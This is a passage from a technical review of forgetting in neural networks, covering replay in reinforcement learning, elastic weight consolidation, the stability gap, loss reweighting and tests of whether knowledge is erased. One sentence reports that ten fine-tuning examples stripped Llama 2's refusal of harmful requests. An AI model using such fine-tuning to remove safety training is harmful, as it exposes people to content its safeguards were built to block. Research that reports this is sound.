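To test whether the changing data alone can cause forgetting, Shen and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with SFT. They first ran GRPO and saved every answer that scored above its group's average. Then they trained two copies of the starting model on those answers, in one pass each. They kept the answers in the order GRPO produced them for one copy and shuffled them for the other. The examples and training settings were the same for both.

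Each cell below shows the result for the original order, then the result for the shuffled order. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss | Single answer right | At least one of 64 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
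| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in every case, by about two-thirds for Llama on coding problems. Its effect on accuracy was mixed because the original order also produced a larger attained gain in all six cases, by 1.6 to 5.4 points. In two cases, that extra gain outweighed the extra forgetting. GRPO's order may have worked as a useful curriculum, introducing new material as the model became ready for it, even though the model forgot some of the old material.

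GRPO drops a prompt once the model has mastered it, but this cannot be the main reason for the difference between the original and shuffled orders. When Shen and colleagues added the right answers from all-correct groups back to the data, the difference remained in every case. For Llama on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.5 points in the original order and 4.1 when shuffled, almost exactly as before. Coverage can also shrink within a prompt, because the model's answers change during training and a solution it used to give may disappear from the data while the prompt stays.

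The experiment shows that the order of the data is enough to cause forgetting. It does not measure how much of the forgetting in live reinforcement learning comes from order, because the model was imitating another network's answers, and SFT on such answers has its own problems.

### Giving the model its old answers back

Shuffling is impossible in a live run because it would require answers the model has not written yet. Shen and colleagues instead used a form of replay, storing the model's own correct answers and mixing some of them into later updates. They added an SFT loss on the stored answers, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual GRPO objective, and chose prompts with low recent success rates more often.

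They compared GRPO with and without replay in eight combinations of task and model. Replay lowered the unrecovered loss in seven and raised single-answer accuracy in seven. The exception on accuracy was Llama on coding problems, which scored 60.5% without replay and 59.6% with it. Replay usually reduced the attained gain, but it reduced forgetting by more. On mathematics, the largest model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5 without replay, and gained 22.1 and lost 4.5 with it. Replay therefore raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

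Much of the skill that replay preserved was present before training. The starting Llama model solved 60.2% of the mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 42.7% after ordinary GRPO and 57.8% after GRPO with replay. On mathematics and coding, GRPO had mostly made the model more reliable on some problems while leaving it unable to solve others. Replay reduced that loss but added little new ability.

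On a set of arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits, forgetting stalled learning. The starting model solved 0.4% of the puzzles in one attempt but 22.4% at least once in 64 attempts, so it had many rare successes to build on. With ordinary GRPO, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps. By the end, it solved 31.8% of the test puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, which suggests that it solved nearly every puzzle either always or never. On the training puzzles, almost every group of attempts gave no learning signal. With replay, the model solved 58.6% in one attempt.

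The unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points without replay and 1.7 with it, so it did not reveal this failure. A puzzle that the model solves once in 64 attempts has a success rate of about 0.016, so losing the ability to solve it hardly changes the average. That can still matter a great deal for later training, which needs at least one success to reinforce.

Two alternatives to replay were less effective. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point can protect only what the model could do at the start, and it also held back new learning. On mathematics, it left more unrecovered loss than replay did. The second alternative compared each answer's reward with the average of earlier rewards for the same prompt, instead of the current group's average, so that a group of all wrong answers still produces a gradient. On coding, this improved accuracy over ordinary GRPO, but forgetting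 remained well above the level with replay, since penalizing wrong answers does not restore a correct answer the model no longer produces.

Stored answers are not always necessary. Qin and colleagues put mastered prompts back into training every few steps and had the current model answer them afresh. These prompts replaced new ones, so the model wrote no more answers than before, whereas Shen and colleagues trained on extra material at each step. Review made up only about 2% of the prompts, but it raised the average score on eight image-reasoning tests from 60.3 to 64.1, compared with 62.0 for the best method that reused stored answers. Fresh answers can help when the model still solves a prompt some of the time. If it no longer solves the prompt at all, training needs a record of an earlier success, because all its fresh answers would be wrong.

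Shen and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights, and larger models may suffer less interference, but their training data would still depend on what the model does. Premise 2 of the argument, that training minimises only part of the true objective, can therefore hold even when the developers have written down the full objective. A skill needs a term in the objective that still produces a gradient at the current policy, and training can remove that gradient without anyone changing the objective.

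## Putting the missing loss terms back

If a model forgets because its training loss leaves out old abilities, putting the missing terms back should prevent the forgetting. The ideal replacement is the joint loss, but developers often no longer have the old data, or cannot afford to train on all of it again, so they minimise an approximation:

L_new + a stand-in for L_old

Most well-known remedies for forgetting fit this formula, as Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) point out in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. Replay estimates the old loss from stored or generated examples. A parameter penalty raises the loss when training changes weights that the old task relied on, and an output-matching penalty raises it when the new model's answers depart from the old model's.

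### From the old loss to a penalty on weights

The best-known parameter penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. One can derive it by expanding the old loss around θ*, the weights at the end of the old training. With Δ = θ − θ*,

L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + ∇L_old(θ*) · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

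The first term is a constant and the second is close to zero near a minimum, which leaves ½ΔᵀHΔ, the standard approximation for how much an update makes a model forget. Anyone who has H can add this term to the new loss without keeping any old examples.

The difficulty is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ of them. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one entry per weight, and estimates it with the Fisher information F, which requires only first derivatives. The training loss becomes

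L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer if the old task depends more on that weight. Several later methods are other approximations to the same quadratic term, as Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021) show in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*.

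Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Networks trained with plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly. EWC reduced the forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting each game as 1 if the agent reached human level. The total stayed below 1 out of 10 without EWC, while agents trained with EWC learned several games. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on such digit tasks, though it slightly impairs new learning.

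### What the diagonal leaves out

The overlapping two-weight example shows what EWC loses by keeping only the diagonal. The weights start at (1, 1), the old point is (1, 1) with target 2, and the new loss is w₁². Every entry of H is 2, so the full quadratic is

½ Δᵀ H Δ = Δ₁² + 2Δ₁Δ₂ + Δ₂² = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

which is exactly the old squared error. A diagonal penalty of strength 1 keeps Δ₁² and Δ₂² but drops the cross term 2Δ₁Δ₂. Gradient descent then ends in different places depending on the stand-in:

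| Term added to the new loss | Final weights | Old squared error | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Full quadratic | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal penalty, strength 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Replay of the old point | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Match to the old output on the new input | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cross term lets a rise in one weight make up for a fall in the other. Without it, raising w₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the penalty, although it would repair the old prediction. The penalised loss is 2 at (0, 2), which fits both points perfectly, but only 1 at (0, 1), where training on the new point alone ends. Adding the penalty therefore means that (0, 2) is no longer a best solution, although it was one of them under the new loss alone.

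Changing the penalty's strength does not help either. With strength λ, w₂ stays at 1 and w₁ ends at λ/(1 + λ), so a stronger penalty reduces error on the old point only by increasing error on the new one.

An incomplete stand-in for the missing loss terms is therefore a partial objective itself, and it can fail in the same way as the loss it was meant to repair. Replay can also fail this way if it covers only some of the old data. Suppose a linear model has three weights, all starting at 1, and two old points, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each with target 2. The new point is (1, 0, 0) with target 0. The weights (0, 2, 2) fit all three points, but if the developers replay only the first old point, training ends at (0, 2, 1). The model still fits the first old point, but its error on the second has risen from 0 to 1, as it would have with no replay.

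The result of output matching depends heavily on which inputs the developers use. On the new input (1, 0), the old model outputs 1, and penalizing departures from that output leads to the same compromise as diagonal EWC. Matching the old output on the old input gives (0, 2). Behavioural cloning and kickstarting differed in the same way in the game and robot experiments. For language models, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares the model with its earlier version on the current task's prompts, so it does not guarantee that other skills survive.

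Yin and colleagues prove that each small enough step on the approximate loss also lowers the true joint loss, as long as the approximate gradient is large compared with two sources of error. One is the error in H multiplied by the distance the weights have moved from θ*. The other grows with the square of that distance and with how quickly the curvature changes. Both are zero at θ*, so after a single old task the approximation is safest at the start of training. Later, the gradient shrinks while the distance grows. In the two-weight example with the diagonal penalty, the guarantee stops holding when w₁ has fallen to 2/3, although the joint loss keeps falling until training stops at w₁ = 0.5.

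### Forgetting when nothing is missing

Hess and colleagues then tested a perfect stand-in. They used Domain CIFAR, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks. Each task has one kind of object from each of 20 broader categories, and the network has to name the category. At every switch to a new task, they added its photographs and kept training on all the earlier ones, so the loss had no missing terms.

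Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply at every switch and then recovered. Researchers call this temporary drop the stability gap. It had received little attention because most experiments measured accuracy only after training on each task had finished.

The two-weight model also has a stability gap. At the switch, the old loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step on the joint loss is the same as a first step on the new loss alone. The old term has no effect until the old prediction has become worse. With a step size of 0.25, the first step takes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), and the old squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The second step reduces it to 0.06, and it then shrinks towards zero as the weights approach (0, 2). Smaller steps lower the peak but do not remove it, and even with very small ones the old error reaches about 0.08. Yet the weights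 could have moved in a straight line from (1, 1) to (0, 2) with no old error at any point.

The network was trained on the true objective and still temporarily lost some of what it had learned. This suggests that objective mismatch is not the only cause of forgetting.

The claim about where training ends still holds, however. In the two-weight example, the joint loss still leads to (0, 2), which the new loss alone never reaches. On Domain CIFAR, the final average accuracy was 52.4% when Hess and colleagues replayed everything and 48.6% when they replayed a fifth of the old photographs. Full replay also made the drop during training smaller. The lowest accuracies on earlier tasks averaged 42.9%, compared with 33.2% under partial replay. In a deep network, the path training takes can also affect where it ends, and Hess and colleagues cite evidence that models do not always recover from the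 drop. A developer who stops training early, or who keeps a model in service while updating it, may also care about the drop itself.

### Changing the path instead of the loss

Earlier research on deep networks suggested that a path of low old loss usually exists between the old solution and the joint one. Hess and colleagues tried to keep training on such a path with gradient projection. If the gradient g of the training loss conflicts with the gradient g_old of the old loss, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method replaces g with

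g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

Gradient projection removes the part of an update step that would raise the old loss. It was originally applied only to the new loss, but Hess and colleagues applied it to the joint loss in preregistered experiments.

A-GEM, which compares each update with the average old gradient, had almost no effect on any of the four benchmarks. GEM, which checks every earlier task separately, slightly raised the average lowest accuracy on rotated digits under full replay, from 86.7% to 87.5%. On photographs from Mini-ImageNet, GEM cut the final accuracy from 28.1% to 3.3%.

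The two-weight example suggests why A-GEM had so little effect. At the switch, g_old is zero, so the update cannot conflict with it. After the first step the old prediction is wrong, and the joint gradient already points towards correcting it. With a step size of 0.25, A-GEM never alters an update. Hess and colleagues also saw few alterations in their runs with full replay.

Runs that made a single pass through the photographs, with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and smaller batches, showed no clear gap to repair. Those runs changed several things at once, but the result resembles the finding by Joshi and colleagues that gentler settings removed most of the forgetting from supervised fine-tuning.

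Later work has mostly confirmed the gap rather than closed it. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reviews research on the gap and describes an experiment in which a straight path of low loss connected the old and joint solutions, but gradient descent with momentum strayed from it at every switch. The paper's own optimiser briefly amplifies the signals inside the network when the network's predictions are uncertain. It reduced the gap on several image benchmarks, with all the old data still in training.

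Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks that had the same physics and rewards but presented the measurements in differently rotated coordinates. After each switch to a new task, the agents practised all the tasks so far in equal shares. With all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. For two of the algorithms, agents with weights on the straight line between the saved versions did about as well on the first task as the saved versions. For the other two, agents along the line did worse, so a path that preserves performance on the first task, if one exists, must be curved.

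Another approach is to introduce the new objective gradually. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) train on

(1 − α) L_old + α L_new

and raise α from 0 to 1 over the first part of training. They found that this reduces the collapse after a switch. The old term eventually disappears, so the final objective is the same partial loss that causes forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. But in the overlapping example, a slow enough change keeps the weights close to the line on which the old error is zero, and they slide along it towards (0, 2). Once they are there, the new loss has no gradient to move them away. When the objective is indifferent, restoring the old term for a while can be enough. When it is opposed, the harm will return once α reaches 1 and training continues.

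### How much each restored term should count

A skill can have a term in the loss and still deteriorate because the term carries too little weight. Suppose that common examples make up a share p_c of the data and rare ones a share p_r, with gradients g_c and g_r. A small step on the full loss raises the loss on the rare examples whenever

g_r · g_c < −(p_r / p_c) ‖g_r‖²

If rare examples are a tenth as common as the others, even a mild conflict between the two groups' gradients is enough for a training step to raise the loss on the rare ones. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition and demonstrates the effect on ten classes of photographs, with five cut to a tenth of their data. Early in training, single steps raised the loss on the rare classes by up to 0.10. After about 200 steps, the loss on the common classes levelled off and the updates began to favour the rare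 ones.

Developers who restore old terms must therefore decide how much weight to give each one, and the right balance may change during training. Phan and colleagues propose RECAP, a method that sets these weights automatically. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-and-text model, mainly on reasoning problems. With reasoning data alone, its score on LISA, a test of marking out objects in pictures, fell from 65.1 to 57.6, though its scores on seven of the other eight benchmarks improved. Adding general image data with equal weights brought the LISA score back to 65.2, and RECAP raised it to 67.2.

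For every objective, RECAP compares the average loss in a recent stretch of training with the average in the stretch before. It then sets the weights by

c = earlier average / recent average

i = standard deviation / (earlier average + recent average)

weight ∝ e^((c + i)/T)

Objectives that are still improving or fluctuating get more weight than those that have settled. With the default T = 5, the differences are small. An objective with c = 1 and i = 0.3 gets 6% more weight than one with c = 1 and i = 0.

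The formula also tends to lower the weight of an old skill as the model forgets it, which is strange for a method meant to prevent forgetting. If the average loss on the skill climbs from 1 to 1.5, for example, c drops to 0.67. RECAP nevertheless beat equal weights on all nine benchmarks, by almost eight points on one. On LISA, though, replay with equal weights had already recovered all of the lost performance, so the replay probably protected old skills more than the reweighting did.

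A more direct method is to measure the forgetting. In *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024) regularly test the model on a few examples from each old dataset and replay more from the datasets it has forgotten most. They report up to 10% less forgetting.

Developers can also set a limit on forgetting and let the weights follow from it. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026) do this in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, with a technique from the control of queues in communication networks. Each old task k has a running total Q_k of how far its loss has exceeded a reference level by more than a tolerance δ:

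Q_k ← max(Q_k + current loss on k − reference loss − δ, 0)

The next round of training minimises V · L_new + Σ Q_k L_k, where the old losses are computed on stored samples. If δ is 0.1 and the loss on an old task ends a round 0.3 above the reference, that task's weight grows by 0.2. Shah and colleagues prove that the shortfall on new tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/V, while the bound on the average running total grows in proportion to V. The developer still has to trade off old tasks against new ones when choosing V.

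The practical version, COLD, uses the model from just before the current task as its reference, so small increases in an old loss can accumulate without raising Q_k. For example, if an old loss rises by exactly δ in each of ten rounds, Q_k stays at zero although the total rise is 10δ. A second version, COLD-ORACLE, compares the model with the best earlier model for each task, but must store all earlier models.

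When tasks conflict, a limit on each task's loss can be too strict for any setting of the weights to satisfy. In the conflicting two-weight example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 0) have targets 1 and 0. The larger of the two squared errors is smallest at w₁ = 1/3, where both are 0.44, so no algorithm can meet a limit of 0.1 on each.

*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the weights move. Its optimiser minimises the new loss while pulling the weights toward the old solution, harder when they stray beyond a fixed distance and more gently when they return. Li and colleagues taught a pretrained image model 200 classes, two at a time, by training a small set of added weights. The model's final accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 0.7% using the standard optimiser Adam and 79.9% when trained on all the classes together. The researchers replayed no old examples, but the classifier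 stored an average for every old class, so the system had some memory of the earlier tasks.

A distance limit is a cruder approximation than EWC's because it treats all directions alike. In the overlapping example, a limit of 1 allows (0, 1), where the old error is 1, and forbids (0, 2), which is 1.41 away. STABLE still did better than EWC on the same model in experiments by Li and colleagues. Pulling harder just after a switch and more gently later may matter more than knowing which weights are important.

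### What full restoration costs

A learner guaranteed never to forget would have to solve an NP-hard problem and would need the perfect memory that Knoblauch and colleagues describe. They sort what the learner might have to remember into groups of equivalent elements, and the learner must store at least one element from each group. This does not necessarily require keeping a copy of every example.

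In the overlapping example, the single old data point is enough to identify all the acceptable weight settings, which form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The diagonal penalty preserves only one setting on that line and a stiffness for each weight. Knoblauch and colleagues think their result explains why replay usually works better than parameter penalties.

Smith and colleagues point out that companies can usually afford to store their old data, but that training large models on it is expensive. If half of the examples in a single pass are old, the pass costs twice as much as one through the new data alone, which for the largest models can mean millions of dollars. Their method keeps the cost the same by dropping one new example for each old one it replays, so the model sees less of the new data.

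A company that fine-tunes a model it has downloaded usually has no original data to replay. EWC does not solve this problem, since someone has to compute the Fisher information from old examples before discarding them. FOGO stores the directions of past updates instead of examples, but it has to record them during the old training. Generative replay uses a second model to imitate the old inputs, but that model must itself be trained on them.

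The remaining option is to find other data that exercise the same skills, as Phan and colleagues did with public image collections. Their results on OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in pictures, suggest that this does not reliably preserve a skill. The original model scored 39.5, and training on reasoning alone lowered that to 38.6. Equal-weight replay scored 38.1, even though it included data for text recognition, and a version with a smaller replay set scored 35.5. Only RECAP, at 39.7, and equal-weight replay with an added KL penalty, at 39.6, returned to the original level. Replay data for a skill may still leave out much of what the model originally learned about it.

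## Whether the knowledge is erased or only no longer expressed

A low test score does not show whether a model has lost a fact or still stores it but no longer produces it when asked. The difference matters to developers because they would have to teach the model a lost fact again.

### Facts that come back without being taught again

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is only no longer expressed. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university and three other attributes. They first trained a language model with random starting weights on biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about people from that group, which taught it a new task but no new facts. Finally, they trained it to answer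 the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people who were not in those biographies.

Within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on questions about the earlier people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took saved versions of the model, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Versions from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the version from the end of training scored 96%. This test was also stricter than the earlier accuracy measure, because it required the whole answer to be right and not just the first token.

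They call such a drop spurious forgetting. In their account, performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of task. The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old task had, and they take this as a sign that those steps undid the old task's alignment.

Learning to answer the new questions lowered accuracy on the old ones, even though both sets had the same format. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* traces the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts in a pretrained language model. In the paper's small memory model, recall of old facts collapses, recovers while training continues on new facts alone, and then slowly erodes. Only this later erosion, which affects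 facts one by one, is permanent. The results for the invented people fit this pattern fairly well. Accuracy on the old questions rose from 10% to 20% without further practice, while the share of facts that could still be recovered fell to 96%.

The test works because the facts are arbitrary. It would work less well for a skill such as summarising, since training on half of the examples could teach the whole skill again. The same doubt applies to another result from Zheng and colleagues. Ten training examples that gave Llama 2 a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised the rate back to about 99%. A model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so this is weaker evidence that any of the original safety training had survived.

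### Freezing the lower layers

If the early steps mainly disrupt access to the facts, preventing that disruption should help. Zheng and colleagues located much of it in the layers nearest the input and tried keeping those layers fixed. The table gives accuracy on the old questions after the model had learned the new ones to at least 99%:

| Method | Old accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 |
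| EWC | 13.5 |
| Generative replay | 18.9 |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 |

Freezing layers needs no old data, but it limits what the model can learn. When the new task was to change thousands of facts in Llama 3, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, whereas freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

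Replaying a fifth of the old questions cannot teach a model the answers to the rest, so most of the 77% must come from facts that were still in the weights. Restoring a small part of the missing loss can apparently keep a model using much more knowledge than that part covers.

In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) tried to measure how deep task alignment goes. Wang scores each position in an answer by how closely the model's output matches the correct token, and defines depth as the number of tokens from the start that score at least 0.7. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, the score was 0.85 at the first token, 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth, and the average depth was 2.8. Wang argues that because each token depends on those before it, a disturbance in the first few can ruin an answer that the model still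 knows. Training that gave later tokens more weight raised the depth to over 12 and cut forgetting from 11.0–12.5% to 2.2–3.1%.

The idea is plausible, but the measurements are hard to interpret. The answers in both of Wang's datasets are category labels, which are usually only a few tokens long, so it is unclear what a depth of 12 means. Wang also places the damage in the output layer, while Zheng and colleagues found it at the input end of the network. Freezing lower layers left the depth almost unchanged, at 2.9, so depth does not explain why freezing helps.

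### Fewer old answers, but better ranked

A model can become less likely to give any of its old answers and still get better at telling the right one from the wrong ones. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measure these two changes separately. Let S be the set of answers used in the old task and y the correct one. The loss on an old question x then splits exactly into two parts:

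−log p(y | x) = −log p(y | x, answer in S) − log p(S | x)

The first part, confusion, is high when the model favours the wrong answer within the set. The second, leakage, is high when the model puts its probability on words outside the set. Suppose the old task was to label reviews "positive" or "negative", and the correct label is "positive":

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.60 | 0.09 |
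| Probability of "negative" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability of anything else | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Confusion | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Leakage | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Total loss | 0.51 | 2.41 |

The total loss has nearly quintupled, and the model almost never gives the right label. Yet its ratio of "positive" to "negative" has risen from 2:1 to 9:1.

Ruscio and colleagues found this pattern when they trained three small language models to judge the sentiment of film reviews and then to sort news by topic. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16. In two runs, confusion fell enough to lower the total loss on the old task, even though the old answers had become less likely. Three runs with Pythia, a model with 410 million weights, ended with zero accuracy on the old task. When the researchers let the model choose only between the two old answers, it was right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, against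 50% for guessing.

Leakage resembles the loss of mass in the mixture model, where the old part stays intact while its share goes to zero. The sentiment task was lost in the answers a user would see, but the models could still tell good reviews from bad ones to some extent. The experiments cover only one order of two tasks with one-word answers. They also rely on restricting the model to a fixed set of answers, which an open-ended skill doesn't have.

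The study also complicates the claim that a gradient from new data pushes old knowledge out. Its optimiser, Adam, combines the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues retraced 13 runs step by step and added up how much each part affected leakage. In every run, the current gradient on balance protected the old answers, while the stored gradients damaged them. Most of the harm came from gradients at least five steps old. These gradients also came from the new task, so the partial loss was still the source of the damage, but the damage occurred through the optimiser's continued use of them.

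Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in all six Adam-trained models tested. For Pythia, accuracy on the old task rose by 6.3 percentage points, while accuracy at choosing between the two old answers changed by only 0.1 points. But among Pythia models that had learned the new task equally well, most of the advantage disappeared.

### Counting answers one by one

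An average score can hide losses, as it can in reinforcement learning. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right both before and after further training, it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others, and the gains don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. Most of their tests are multiple choice, so they also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. With k options and accuracies a before and b after, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn wrong is

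(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options and an accuracy of 60% both times, the formula gives 5.3%, so about 5 of the 15 lost answers in the example would be due to chance and 10 would be real losses. The formula assumes that the two guesses are independent. If a model tends to repeat its guesses, fewer answers would change by chance, and the correction would understate real forgetting.

They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after various kinds of further training. All figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing:

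| Model after further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, more pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, more pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 32B, reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenMath2 8B, mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |

In the first row, the average moved by less than one point, although about one answer in six changed. The model lost 6.2% and gained 17.8% on multiple-choice mathematics, but lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% on a group of tests of general knowledge, reading and counting.

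Most of these losses are small compared with those in many continual-learning experiments, and models trained on a broad mix of data generally lost less than those trained only on mathematics or code. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but they compared finished models that differed in starting point, data and much else, so their result does not refute the controlled comparisons by Shenfeld and colleagues.

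Even item-by-item counts record only the answers a model gives. When Harmon and colleagues tested code models with a plain chat prompt instead of a few worked examples, forgetting looked much worse, partly because the models buried their answers in program code. The researchers note that when an answer changes from right to wrong, the change may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

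### Forgetting without a fall in performance

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting by changes in a learner's predictions rather than by its performance. It considers a learner that trains on data generated from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they don't, the learner has lost some of what it had.

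A coin shows how this works. A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and starts with every bias of the coin equally likely, sees three heads and one tail. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it imagines another head, that rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, it falls to 4/7. It imagines heads two-thirds of the time, so the average is

2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3

and its prediction has not drifted. Now take a learner that also starts at 2/3 but uses gradient descent on a number φ, with the probability of heads equal to 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). After one step of size 1, its prediction is 0.736 for an imagined head and 0.507 for an imagined tail. The average is 0.660, slightly below 2/3, so by this definition it forgets.

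Sanati and colleagues measure a learner's propensity to forget as the divergence between its original predictions about the future and its average predictions after k imagined updates. They prove that this divergence is zero for exact Bayesian learning. In neural networks trained by gradient descent, it was above zero throughout, even when the network had a single task and the data never changed, and it rose sharply when the task changed. Some forgetting went along with faster learning, and the networks that learned most efficiently were not the ones that forgot least.

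Under this definition of forgetting, a network can forget even when its training loss covers everything its designers care about. Networks in the stability-gap experiments similarly got worse temporarily while all the old data was still in the loss. Missing loss terms would then explain why forgetting increases when the task changes, but not why it occurs at all.

The theorem about Bayesian learners nonetheless gives the argument some support. If the losses are negative log-probabilities of the data and all weights start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

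−log p(θ | old and new data) = L_old(θ) + L_new(θ) + constant

An exact Bayesian learner can discard the old examples and still keep the whole old loss, because its beliefs about the weights encode that loss. Sanati and colleagues identify it as one of only two kinds of learner that do not forget; the other ignores new data altogether. An ordinary network keeps only a single setting of the weights, which is not enough to reconstruct the old loss.

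The same event can also count as forgetting under one definition but not the other. In the conflicting two-weight example, this Bayesian learner would end with an average w₁ of 0.2 and an error of 0.64 on the old point, where it had none before. This is forgetting when measured by performance, but under Sanati and colleagues' definition the learner has only updated its beliefs in response to contrary evidence.

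However, their definition covers only the parts of a learner that affect its predictions, so it can't be used to tell whether a model still stores a fact, such as a birthday, that it never expresses.

### What would show erasure

No single failed test shows that a model has lost knowledge. A first requirement for that conclusion is that the model does no better than chance when the prompt includes worked examples or restricts it to the old answers. For arbitrary facts, one can add a test by Zheng and colleagues, which trains the model on some of the old questions. If its answers to the others do not improve, the facts are probably missing or badly damaged.

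A more sensitive test is how fast the model relearns. If it needs as much training as a comparable network that never had the knowledge, little useful knowledge can be left. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to behave like one that had never had a certain ability. The trained model still regained the ability faster than a model that had never had it, so matching behaviour does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

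Even deliberate erasure can be incomplete. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) removed individual clauses from networks that compute logical formulas. Training on unrelated clauses could restore a removed clause, and this training moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction from the erasure.

The best evidence of erasure among these studies comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted. At various points during this second stage, the study returned the network to the original grammar and counted the steps until it used the deleted rules nearly as often as it should. After moderate fine-tuning, the network relearned rules at levels two to four of the grammar much faster than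 a network with random weights learned them. After long fine-tuning, it relearned them no faster than the random network did.

A network can also relearn slowly because training has made the old behaviour very unlikely, whether or not any knowledge of it remains. At the lowest level of the grammar, the fine-tuned network always took longer to learn the deleted rules than a network starting from scratch, because it first had to undo a strong preference against them.

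## Alignment training that costs abilities, and later training that costs alignment

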